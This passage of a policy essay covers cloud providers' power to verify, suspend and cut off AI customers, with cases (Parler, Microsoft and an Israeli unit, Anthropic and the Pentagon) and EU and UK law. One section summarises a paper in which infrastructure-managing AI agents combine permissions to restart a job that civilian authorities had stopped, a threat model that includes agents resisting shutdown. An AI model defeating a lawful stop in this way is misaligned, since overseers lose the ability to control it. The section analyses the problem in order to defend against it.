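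A high compute threshold solves most of this problem. Egan and Heim expected only a few providers to have customers above it, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, all of which can afford the staff. The 2024 rule would have been much harder on small firms because it covered every seller of infrastructure. Lower thresholds would catch more of the dangerous customers, so legislators have to decide how much competition they are willing to lose to catch them. They could reduce that loss by letting small providers use an approved outside service to verify customers, as long as the service rather than a hyperscaler holds the data.

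### Matching the check to the customer

A sensible law would require very little of most customers. For an ordinary account, a provider could confirm a means of payment and working contact details, and then respond to clear signs of abuse, such as a machine that starts attacking other machines. The provider wouldn't look at customers' files or ask about their plans.

Customers who want enough compute to train a leading model, or access to a model with important safeguards removed, would go through the full identity check, which would require them to name their owners, explain their purpose and disclose any sub-tenants. The few companies at this level can handle the paperwork, and false alarms are manageable because staff can examine each customer properly. The same rule should apply to a hyperscaler's own AI laboratory, with an outside party doing the checking.

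A statistical flag alone should not be enough to report a customer to the government. A provider could be required to report only after a person has reviewed the case and found specific evidence of a serious crime, a false identity or a breach of a licence. The government should publish how many reports it receives and how many lead to further action, because without those numbers nobody will know whether the system helps catch criminals.

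Such a law would barely affect the hospital company, which would have to give the cloud company a phone number for someone with authority over the account and keep it up to date. On the night of the suspicious sign-in, that number would be more useful than information about the hospital company's shareholders, because the intruder may control the company's email and the cloud company would need to warn someone other than the intruder.

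## When may a provider cut off a customer, and who restrains the provider?

If nobody at the hospital company answers the phone, the cloud company has to decide alone whether to switch off machines that may be running a sabotaged medical model. It probably has the legal right to switch them off, but it could use the same right against a rival developer or a customer that a government dislikes.

### What the contract allows

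The June 2026 customer agreement from AWS shows how much freedom a provider can reserve for itself. AWS may suspend some or all of a customer's services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that any of these conditions holds:

- The customer's use is a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could harm other customers' systems, could expose someone to liability, or could be fraudulent.
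- The customer has seriously broken the agreement or hasn't paid.
- The customer is insolvent or has stopped operating normally.

The notice can therefore arrive at the same time as the shutdown. The suspension clause doesn't require AWS to hear the customer's side first or consult anyone outside the company. Customers are also responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, even if an intruder does it, so AWS could suspend the hospital company because somebody broke into its account.

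Closing an account usually takes longer than suspending one. AWS can close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice, although it generally promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important feature. It can close an account immediately if the problem behind a suspension can't be fixed or the customer hasn't fixed it within 30 days. It can also do so to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which officials can make without going to a judge.

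After a closure without cause, AWS leaves the customer's files in place for 30 days, and the customer can retrieve them if it has paid its bills. AWS makes no such promise when it closes an account for breach or at a government's request, so a developer that keeps its only copy of a model on AWS could lose it.

### Switching off a model

To cut off a customer who rents machines, a provider typically disables the customer's passwords and access keys, blocks network traffic and stops the machines. Whatever was in memory disappears, but files on disk normally stay until somebody deletes them. The hospital assistant would stop answering, but the altered weights would stay in storage. A developer training a model would lose any progress made since the last saved copy.

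Investigators may prefer to disconnect a machine from the network but leave it running, because evidence of an intruder may exist only in its memory. The provider also has to disable any software that automatically restarts stopped programs, or the model may start running again within seconds.

On a managed service, a cut-off can affect a single customer, which makes it more precise and also easier to use carelessly.

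### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On January 9, 2021, three days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend the company's account the following night. AWS made the decision itself, citing 98 posts encouraging violence that it had reported to Parler over several weeks. It later told a court that Parler's chief executive had admitted to a backlog of 26,000 complaints about content.

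AWS offered to preserve Parler's data and help it move, but Parler was still mostly offline for about five weeks, until it found another host. The revenue Amazon lost from Parler would have been trivial for Amazon.

Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. On January 21 a federal judge, Barbara Rothstein, declined to order AWS to restore the service. The contract allowed immediate suspension, and Parler hadn't denied that it was breaking the terms. At the time, AWS could also terminate the contract immediately on any ground for suspension, so the current agreement is somewhat more favorable to customers. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued again in a state court.

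The evidence was unusually easy to check, because the posts were public and AWS had been complaining about them for weeks. But the court reviewed AWS's decision to suspend Parler only after the site had gone offline, and mostly considered whether the contract allowed the suspension. A customer with a much better record could also lose if its contract gives the provider a broad enough right to suspend it.

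### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure. An earlier review for Microsoft had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken the company's terms. After the report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a new review.

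On September 25 Brad Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that it had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without opening the customer's files.

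A provider can therefore investigate a serious allegation without searching a customer's data, but someone else may have to make the allegation first. Smith credited the *Guardian* with providing information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained itself because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Microsoft published no figure for the lost business, and it kept its other work with Israel, including cybersecurity. It discussed the decision with the ministry but announced no independent appeal. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to AWS. If so, the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft after the cut-off.

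### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the largest dispute of 2026, a customer instead punished a supplier for restricting how its product could be used. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to force it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused, called the two threats contradictory, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

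President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic received formal notice by email on March 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and two days later the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She considered the government's evidence thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. The government later abandoned that claim and argued that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government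 had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech and had penalised the company without first giving it a hearing.

A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

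Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, compared with having judges manage military technology during a war.

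How much a customer should fear a sudden shutdown depends on who can shut the model down. Anthropic told the court that it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that the company couldn't see how the department used Claude. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) adds that even updates need approval from the government and its cloud provider, AWS. A model might still refuse a request because of its training, but in practice only the department, and perhaps its cloud company, can stop the whole system.

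The cloud companies had to decide whether to keep selling Claude. Hegseth's first order barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. Amazon and Google are defence contractors and supply most of Anthropic's compute, so Anthropic could have closed if they had obeyed the order literally. The formal notice was narrower, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only Claude's use as a direct part of military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

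Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that all three providers kept offering Claude outside defence work. All three are investors in Anthropic, so they had strong commercial reasons to do so. They might have been more cautious with a small developer that no cloud company had invested in. Lin's August ruling also blocked the order against contractors.

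The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable concern about depending on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of critical AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. That uncertainty is a good reason for a military to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for its payroll.

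### How enforcement becomes coercion

A provider can win concessions by threatening a shutdown, even if a court would eventually rule against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $10 million a day and needs three weeks to move to another cloud, so a suspension would cost it $210 million. If its provider hints at a "security review" while the two are negotiating an exclusive contract, the developer may accept terms that cost it $100 million. The provider then doesn't have to carry out the threat, so there may be no suspension for a judge to review.

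Governments can also act through providers. In 2025, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The sanctions were law, but the episode shows that an office in one country can lose a basic service because of a political decision in another. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's similar warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

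### When a lawful stop doesn't work

Restraining the people who can shut off a system is useful only if the shutoff works. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) considers what happens when AI agents manage the infrastructure that a government relies on to stop other AI systems. In the paper, a government would first declare which kinds of control it can't do without, such as the power to terminate a certain class of job. It would also specify how soon an order must take effect, how long the effect must last, which breakdowns it must survive, and what would count as proof.

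Compute-sovereignty capture occurs when such an order fails and the authorities have no independent way to restore control, even if they still own the chips and have every legal power. A backup switch isn't independent if it uses the same login system as the agents it is supposed to stop.

The paper's threat model includes agents that resist being stopped, old records that change what agents do later, people who take over the control system, and a provider that stands between the government and its machines. Its worked example covers only an accident, in which reasonable rules combine badly. Civilian leaders have just stopped a dangerous job, and five agents have these powers:

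| Agent | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Planner | Label a job critical |
| Scheduler | Label a job critical and create a standby copy of it |
| Cyber defence | Flag an official who isn't on the emergency roster |
| Identity | Cancel a flagged official's login and extend emergency roles |
| Continuity | Restart a critical job if it has a standby copy or if a flag has voided the stop |

No agent can undo the stop alone. But the scheduler can label the job critical and make a copy that the stop order doesn't cover, which the continuity agent can then start. Or the planner can label the job critical and the cyber-defence agent can flag the official who stopped it. The flag voids the order, and the continuity agent restarts the original job.

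Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents, and 10 of those groups can defeat the stop. Eight of the 10 include both the scheduler and the continuity agent. The other two include the planner, cyber defence and continuity agents but not the scheduler. Checking each agent on its own, starting from the moment of the stop, would find nothing wrong.

Emergency powers combine in the same way. The example has four powers, each approved by a different office, so there are 16 possible combinations, including using none. Seven of these combinations let the job restart, but no single power is enough on its own.

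Even if the civilians can see the copy and order it to stop, the scheduler can make another one, so better monitoring doesn't solve the problem. The civilians have to remove the power to restart the job before or when they halt it, or record the stop somewhere the agents can't change. That record has to cover the job's successors as well, and machines must not restart anything when they can't reach the record. As a result, harmless jobs may also fail to restart during an outage.

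Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand, with no code or experiment. The agents follow fixed rules and have no goals, and Sahoo and Shenk assume the rule that a flag voids an order. A careful reviewer could also have found the danger by testing the continuity agent with a job already labelled critical and copied. The paper doesn't show that anyone has lost control of real infrastructure this way, or how likely that is.

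The restart problem is more realistic, because common cloud software restarts programs that somebody has stopped. Providers also have a reason to leave this feature on, since customers pay them to keep services running. A contract should therefore say that a lawful stop doesn't count against the provider's uptime promise.

### Safety brakes and national laboratories

Microsoft has argued for several years that AI needs an emergency stop. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Smith (2023) called for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure. Smith's latest appeal to Congress is based on a December 2026 white paper that calls for an "externally controlled safety brake" on high-consequence systems. The brake would be tested in advance and could pause, isolate or terminate unauthorized activity. Each agent would also have an accountable owner and limited permissions enforced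 by software outside the model.

A shutdown control held by a cloud company might count as "externally controlled" for a customer's model, since the company is outside that model. But if that were the only control, nobody independent could stop the cloud company's own models. For those, a regulator or court needs a way to enforce an order without relying on the company's goodwill. At a minimum, that requires independent evidence that the machines have stopped and that nobody can restart them.

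The white paper calls for legislation to authorise graduated measures before a crisis. Governments would first ask for information, tests and safeguards, and could eventually restrict access to compute or take "stronger public control". According to Constantin, Smith also suggested that lawmakers consider limiting how much compute private companies use for the most advanced work. The remark to CNBC about a national laboratory goes further, suggesting that Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic perhaps shouldn't hold such compute.

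A national laboratory would remove a hyperscaler's power to favour its own models or protect a customer it partly owns. But it would let the government decide whom to cut off, and the Anthropic dispute is a reason to worry about that. An administration that punished a supplier for its public criticism could also deny laboratory time to researchers it disliked. The laboratory would need published rules for access, a regulator that doesn't run it, and judges who can act quickly. Without them, the compute would still have an unaccountable owner, and this one would have coercive powers that a company lacks.

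### Which restraints would work?

The easiest way to restrain a provider is to have it publish its criteria for suspending customers. AWS already publishes its terms, but phrases such as "could subject us... to liability" cover almost anything. Better criteria would specify what evidence the provider needs and who inside the company can approve a suspension. The provider should also publish how often it uses each ground for suspension, so that outsiders can see whether it treats competitors more harshly than other customers.

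Independent review can correct a mistake that the rules allow. A reviewer who understands cloud systems could examine the evidence within a day or two, in private if the evidence concerns a security flaw. The provider shouldn't choose the reviewer for each case, just as a factory shouldn't choose its pollution auditor. Review is still weak if the provider is free to ignore the result.

Courts can order a provider to reconnect a customer, but they can be slow. Parler waited ten days for a decision on emergency relief, which is a very long time for a website, even if it is quick for a court. Anthropic sued in March and didn't get its final district court judgment until late August. Courts are most useful when they have a law to apply besides the contract, as they had the Constitution in Anthropic's case. But the First Amendment restrains only the government, so it wouldn't help a developer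 against a cloud company that acted on its own.

Graduated steps limit the damage from a wrong decision. In the hospital case, they might go like this:

1. Warn the customer through a contact the intruder doesn't control.
2. Disable the suspicious password and save a copy of the evidence.
3. Block further changes to the model while the assistant keeps running.
4. If the evidence of tampering is strong, stop the altered model and help the customer restore its clean copy.
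5. Suspend the whole account only if the danger continues.

The second and third steps would protect patients from further changes with almost no disruption to the hospitals. They wouldn't undo changes the intruder had already made, so the provider can't wait long before taking the fourth. A provider may skip steps when a rented machine is attacking someone.

A duty to keep essential services running matters most when the customer is at fault but its users aren't. If the company that supplies the hospitals' assistant stops paying, the cloud company could keep the assistant running for 60 days at the customer's expense, or let the hospitals pay directly. It should always let customers retrieve lawful files, although it may hold back stolen weights or evidence of a crime. The duty to keep services running can't be absolute, because sometimes the service itself is dangerous. Keeping services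 running also costs money, so large providers should have a greater duty than small ones.

Whether a provider should act before or after a review depends on urgency. In an emergency, it should take the narrowest step that stops the harm and get a review immediately afterwards. Otherwise, it should give notice and get a review first, because a mistaken shutdown harms the customer far more than a week's delay harms anyone.

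### Duty, permission and abuse

A provider seems to have a duty to refuse service when it has credible evidence that its machines are helping to cause serious harm, smaller steps won't stop it, and a shutdown wouldn't cause more harm than it prevents. A machine that is breaking into a bank easily meets this test, as does one running stolen weights to plan attacks. Microsoft's decision on the Israeli unit probably meets it too, if the evidence showed mass surveillance of civilians. The duty to stop taking part remains even though the unit could move to another cloud. A provider must also obey a valid court order, although it may challenge one it thinks is unlawful.

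A provider may refuse a customer, but is not required to, when the use is lawful, people reasonably disagree about it, and the customer can go elsewhere. Anthropic was entitled to withhold Claude from autonomous weapons it considered unsafe, and the Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier. Amazon's treatment of Parler is harder to judge. Amazon had a published rule, weeks of complaints and specific evidence, but it gave one day's notice, which was short for a service with millions of users. The fewer alternatives a customer has, the weaker the provider's right to refuse, and advocates of neutral infrastructure are right about this much.

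A provider abuses its power to cut off customers when it uses that power for a reason other than the one it gives. A cloud company would do this by inventing a security concern to slow down a rival's product launch, by threatening a customer who complained to a regulator, or by withholding a developer's model weights until the developer signed a new contract. Dropping a lawful customer because an official asked, with no legal order and no chance for the customer to respond, would also be an abuse. If the hospital company had just published an audit showing that its provider was swapping models, and the provider then moved to suspend it over a suspicious sign-in, someone outside the provider should see the log before the assistant is shut off.

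## Which laws already bind providers, and what do they leave out?

Few laws would help the hospital company get an outsider access to its provider's log. Legislators have written rules for cloud companies mainly to keep services running, protect personal data and open up markets. The law protects a model's integrity mainly when doing so also serves one of those aims.

### How the EU AI Act reaches a host

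The EU's AI Act puts nearly all its duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. A company that only rents out machines does neither, so the Act affects it mainly through customers who need its help to comply.

If the hospital assistant is a medical device that needs outside assessment, the Act treats it as high-risk. The hospital company, as its developer, must then protect it against people who try to change its behaviour by exploiting security flaws. The assistant must also log events automatically, and the company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The company can't do this alone when the model runs on somebody else's machines. Article 25 therefore requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must set out the information,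 technical access and other help the developer will get.

The rule requiring this agreement is sensible but weak. The Act's introductory text gives training, testing and software integration as examples of what suppliers do. A managed model service probably fits that description, but a company that only rents out machines could argue that it doesn't. The agreement also isn't on the Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. And a small company can't negotiate with a hyperscaler, so it will probably get the hyperscaler's standard terms.

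Amendments in 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a stricter duty. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for its "physical infrastructure", even if another company owns that infrastructure. Anthropic therefore has to get this security from Amazon and Google by contract, and it has far more bargaining power than the hospital company.

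A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. Developers who sign it agree to protect their models against insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, a standard roughly equal to RAND's level 3. They also agree to report a serious security breach, such as theft of the weights, within five days. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can't fine the host for the same failure unless the host is also the developer.

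A host that changes a model enough can become its developer in law. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the compute used for the original training. Lowering a model's numerical precision takes a tiny fraction of that, so a managed service can make a model noticeably worse without taking on any of the developer's duties.

### NIS2 and the duty to report

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, binds cloud companies and data centres directly, whether or not they host AI. It covers medium-sized and large ones. They have to manage security risks with measures such as access controls, backups, encryption and checks on their own suppliers, and their directors must approve those measures. After a significant incident, the company reports in stages:

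1. Within 24 hours of learning of the incident, it sends the national authority an early warning and states whether it suspects an attack.
2. Within 72 hours, it gives a first assessment of how serious the incident is.
3. Within a month of that assessment, it sends a final report on the likely cause and the remedies.

The hospital company's break-in may not count as a significant incident. Under EU rules from October 2024, a cloud incident is significant if a service is completely down for more than 30 minutes, or if a suspected attacker has compromised the integrity of data connected with the service. Overwritten weights sound like compromised data, but the intruder used a customer's password, so the cloud company could say that nothing went wrong with its own service. The hospital company may also have no duty to report, because it could be too small for the directive or in a sector the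 directive doesn't cover.

NIS2 also comes closer than other general European rules to requiring providers to warn customers about tampering. Where appropriate, a provider must promptly notify customers of significant incidents that are likely to disrupt its service. If a significant threat may affect customers, the provider must tell them what they can do about it. A suspicious sign-in linked to earlier break-ins could be such a threat, though the provider initially decides whether it is.

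NIS2 requires national laws to set the maximum fine for large cloud companies at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because NIS2 is a directive, it takes effect through each country's own legislation. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states for not fully adopting it.

Neither the reporting rules nor the fines fit a provider that secretly swaps models. A regulator could argue that a swap compromises the service's authenticity, which the directive protects. But legislators designed reporting for accidents and attacks, and a provider that cheats is unlikely to report itself.

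### Special rules for banks' suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further, because one failure at a cloud company could stop many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to put certain terms in their technology contracts, including rights to inspect important suppliers and plans for leaving them. It also lets EU supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers for this oversight, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

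A supervisor can demand documents from a designated supplier, inspect its buildings and recommend changes. If the supplier doesn't cooperate, it can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A supplier with a turnover of €200 billion a year would face up to about €5.5 million a day, or about €1 billion over six months.

The penalty applies to providers that refuse to supply information, allow inspections or file follow-up reports. A provider that rejects a recommendation only has to explain why within 60 days, although the supervisor can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. They will hesitate to do so, because a bank that leaves its cloud provider in a hurry may cause the disruption the regulators fear.

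Britain has a similar system that covers fewer companies. Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026) reports that the government designated units of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as critical third parties to the financial sector from July 13, 2026. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them jointly. The companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The regulators can't fine them, but can give them directions, criticise them publicly, and restrict or ban their services to financial firms.

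Google welcomed the British framework on the condition that regulators implement it well. That isn't surprising, since large banks' contracts already include much of what the framework requires, and one set of supervisors is easier to deal with than hundreds of customers.

NIS2 makes large European hospitals check the security of their own suppliers, but no supervisor inspects AWS on behalf of hospitals as a group, as one does for banks. Patients benefit from the banking rules only when the same machines and staff serve both banks and hospitals.

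### A British bill and a European proposal

Britain's general cybersecurity rules date from 2018 and already cover cloud companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, extended them to large data centres and to companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. It set deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for incident reports, like those in NIS2, and maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. It also required cloud companies and data centres to notify customers when an incident was likely to harm them. That requirement would help the hospital company more than the fines would, because it doesn't let the provider decide whether a warning is appropriate.

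The European Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. Before proposing it, the Commission said it aimed to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to set common rules for the cloud services that governments buy. These are mainly industrial policy goals, but purchasing rules could help integrity if governments used them to require attestation.

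### Amazon and Microsoft become DMA gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the most important structural law in this area and puts special duties on very large platforms. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers for cloud services.

Designation as a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) usually depends on size. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that a company normally needs annual turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, and that its service needs 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. AWS and Azure didn't meet these thresholds. Cloud providers mostly sell through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. But the Commission can also designate a company after investigating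 matters such as lock-in and switching costs. It opened two such investigations in November 2025, and the Dutch competition authority took part, according to *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (Kitson, 2026).

The European Commission gives its reasons for the designation in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. AWS and Azure are the EU's two largest clouds and have led the market for nearly two decades. Many businesses in industries such as healthcare, finance and travel need them to serve consumers. Their size, range of products and proprietary technology make customers dependent on them and less able to leave. The Commission also found that their large investments in AI reinforce both their market position and this dependence.

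The two companies have until June 2027 to comply. Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, and Kirkwood describe four main duties:

- Customers must be able to move their data out continuously and in real time.
- The companies may not restrict customers from switching between different software that runs on their clouds.
- They may not use information from services they host to compete with those services.
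- They may not punish customers for ending a contract, for example with disproportionate fees.

The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and up to 20% for repeated breaches.

The duty not to exploit hosted data is the most useful one for AI developers. Amazon and Microsoft both train their own models, and this duty prohibits them from studying a rival's usage on their cloud to improve those models. But it doesn't cover Google Cloud, which hosts Anthropic, a rival of Google's own AI lab. These DMA duties apply to each service separately, and Google is a gatekeeper only for other products.

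The duties also leave out equal access to chips. The DMA requires fair terms of access only for app stores, search engines and social networks, so it doesn't clearly stop a cloud company from giving its in-house team the best chips first. Its interoperability rules, which make products from different companies work together, don't apply to the cloud yet either. The EU's antitrust chief, Teresa Ribera, said regulators were checking whether to extend them so that customers could more easily use several clouds at once, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026). A third investigation, into whether the DMA suits cloud services, is still open.

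The DMA adds to the EU's Data Act, which has applied to cloud companies of every size since September 2025. A customer can generally leave with two months' notice. The old provider then has 30 days to help it move, or up to seven months if a faster move is technically impossible. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

### The companies' objections

Both companies rejected the decision. Amazon will challenge it in court, and Microsoft objects that regulators ignored Google Cloud's growing power, as Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*.

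Google Cloud has been gaining market share while AWS and Microsoft lose it. As Microsoft argues, rules that bind only the two leaders could push customers towards Google, which has the same conflicts of interest. This is a better argument for adding Google than for leaving Microsoft out, and the Commission can open another investigation into Google.

Amazon argues that the designation could deter investment in European infrastructure, slow access to AI and raise costs. It made the same argument in June, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. Customers who can't easily leave are profitable, and a company will build less if it expects to earn less from each customer. But the DMA doesn't cap prices or force Amazon to share its data centres with rivals. The Data Act had also already made switching easier, so the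 DMA probably reduces Amazon's expected profit by less than Amazon implies.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, disputes the legal basis in *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026). It argues that businesses don't rely on clouds to reach European consumers, and that ordinary antitrust law should deal with any harm. A cloud doesn't introduce customers to a business as an app store does. But doctors can't reach the hospital assistant if the machines running it are off, so in that sense the cloud is a gateway.

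Ordinary antitrust law is also slow. The European Commission opened its case about Google's shopping results in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. A cloud customer with a similar complaint could be out of business before the case was decided.

Britain's competition authority shares some of the Commission's concerns. It concluded that competition in cloud services "is not working well" and called for further investigation of AWS and Microsoft, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*.

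### Should cloud companies be regulated like utilities?

Some American scholars want to go well beyond the DMA. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued that a few companies dominate the lower layers of the AI industry, and that governments should use tools they once applied to railways, telephone networks and power companies. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) turns similar ideas into sample legislation for Congress. The legislation includes structural separation, neutrality, interoperability and customer checks, and would classify cloud services as critical infrastructure.

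Ramzanali argues for separation because a hyperscaler's parent company can supply, compete with, invest in and buy from the same customer all at once. Prices are also hard to compare, because hyperscalers give private discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount, and free credits to others.

A neutrality rule addresses unequal treatment without breaking up the company. It might require a published price list and a single queue for scarce chips. But if an independent developer and a cloud company's own laboratory both pay $3 per chip-hour, the developer has lost $3, while the laboratory's payment stays within the group. The laboratory can therefore outbid the developer at little real cost to the group, even though the published prices are the same for both.

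Structural separation would solve this by forbidding the owner of a large cloud to own an AI laboratory. American railways are a precedent. Some owned coal mines and could favour their own coal over their rivals', so in 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. A milder version would keep both businesses under one owner but give the cloud its own board, accounts and staff.

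Either version has drawbacks. A company that runs both businesses can design its chips around its models, and it can build data centres at less risk because its own laboratory is a reliable first customer. Separation would also end deals in which a hyperscaler funds a young developer, and some of those developers might never have become competitors without the money.

The best evidence about investment comes from telephone networks. Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller (2012) studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries over ten years and found that rules forcing network owners to give rivals access reduced investment, both across the industry and by individual companies. The comparison with cloud providers is imperfect because those rules also controlled the price of access. A cloud company under a neutrality rule could still set its own prices, as long as it charged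 every customer the same.

The cloud market also looks less like a natural monopoly than a telephone network does. The top three clouds hold two-thirds of the market, which Ramzanali compares with 63% for the top three American passenger airlines and 68% for fixed broadband. That concentration is high, but SpaceX and Anthropic both entered the top ten in 2026, faster than anyone could have built a second telephone network.

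A reasonable next step for the largest clouds therefore seems to be equal treatment, checked by outside audits, and a barrier that keeps customers' secrets from the in-house laboratory. Full separation would be justified if the audits kept finding favouritism or the barrier failed.

### Do structural duties make AI safer?

Easier switching gives providers a reason to behave well. Suppose a managed service quietly gives the hospital company a worse model, which costs it €50,000 a year in complaints and corrections. If the company looks ahead only two years, it will expect to lose €100,000 by staying, so it will stay if moving to another cloud costs €120,000 but leave if portability rules reduce that cost to €40,000.

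But the same rules help customers whom a provider has refused to serve. If its site had been fully portable, Parler might have been back online within days of its suspension instead of weeks. A company cut off for misusing a powerful model would benefit in the same way.

Portability rules probably help criminals less than they appear to, because a criminal with a downloaded model and standard software can already move to another provider in an afternoon. The rules mainly help customers who have built large systems with one cloud's own tools, and most of those are ordinary businesses. Developers who train very large models are the exception, but few providers have enough chips for them. Those providers could all make the same checks before accepting a new customer, since a right to take one's data away doesn't include a right to be accepted somewhere else.

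Using two clouds at once also has mixed effects on safety. If each cloud is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, a developer that can run its model on either would lose service for only about 32 seconds a year. But if thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the weights from each cloud, keeping a copy on both nearly doubles the risk, to about 2%. The extra copy makes sense for the hospital company, which mostly needs its assistant to stay available and whose model is largely public. A developer of dangerous, secret models might do better with one very secure provider and an encrypted backup.

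Carelessly written neutrality rules could damage safety. A duty to serve everyone on equal terms might prevent a provider from refusing a customer who is attacking a bank, or at least let the customer's lawyers argue that it does. The old law of innkeepers and carriers had exceptions for dangerous guests and goods, and a cloud law would need similar exceptions. Providers would then be tempted to call a competitor dangerous, so an outsider would need the power to review refusals.

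European law already requires a small part of that review. The Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give a specific reason when they suspend a customer because its content is illegal or breaks their terms. The rule probably doesn't cover a suspension over a suspicious sign-in, since that isn't based on the customer's content.

Separation has a clearer safety benefit, because it would remove a cloud company's reason to shield a developer it partly owns. But it would also give the company less reason to guard that developer's weights, so a separation law should come with a security standard.

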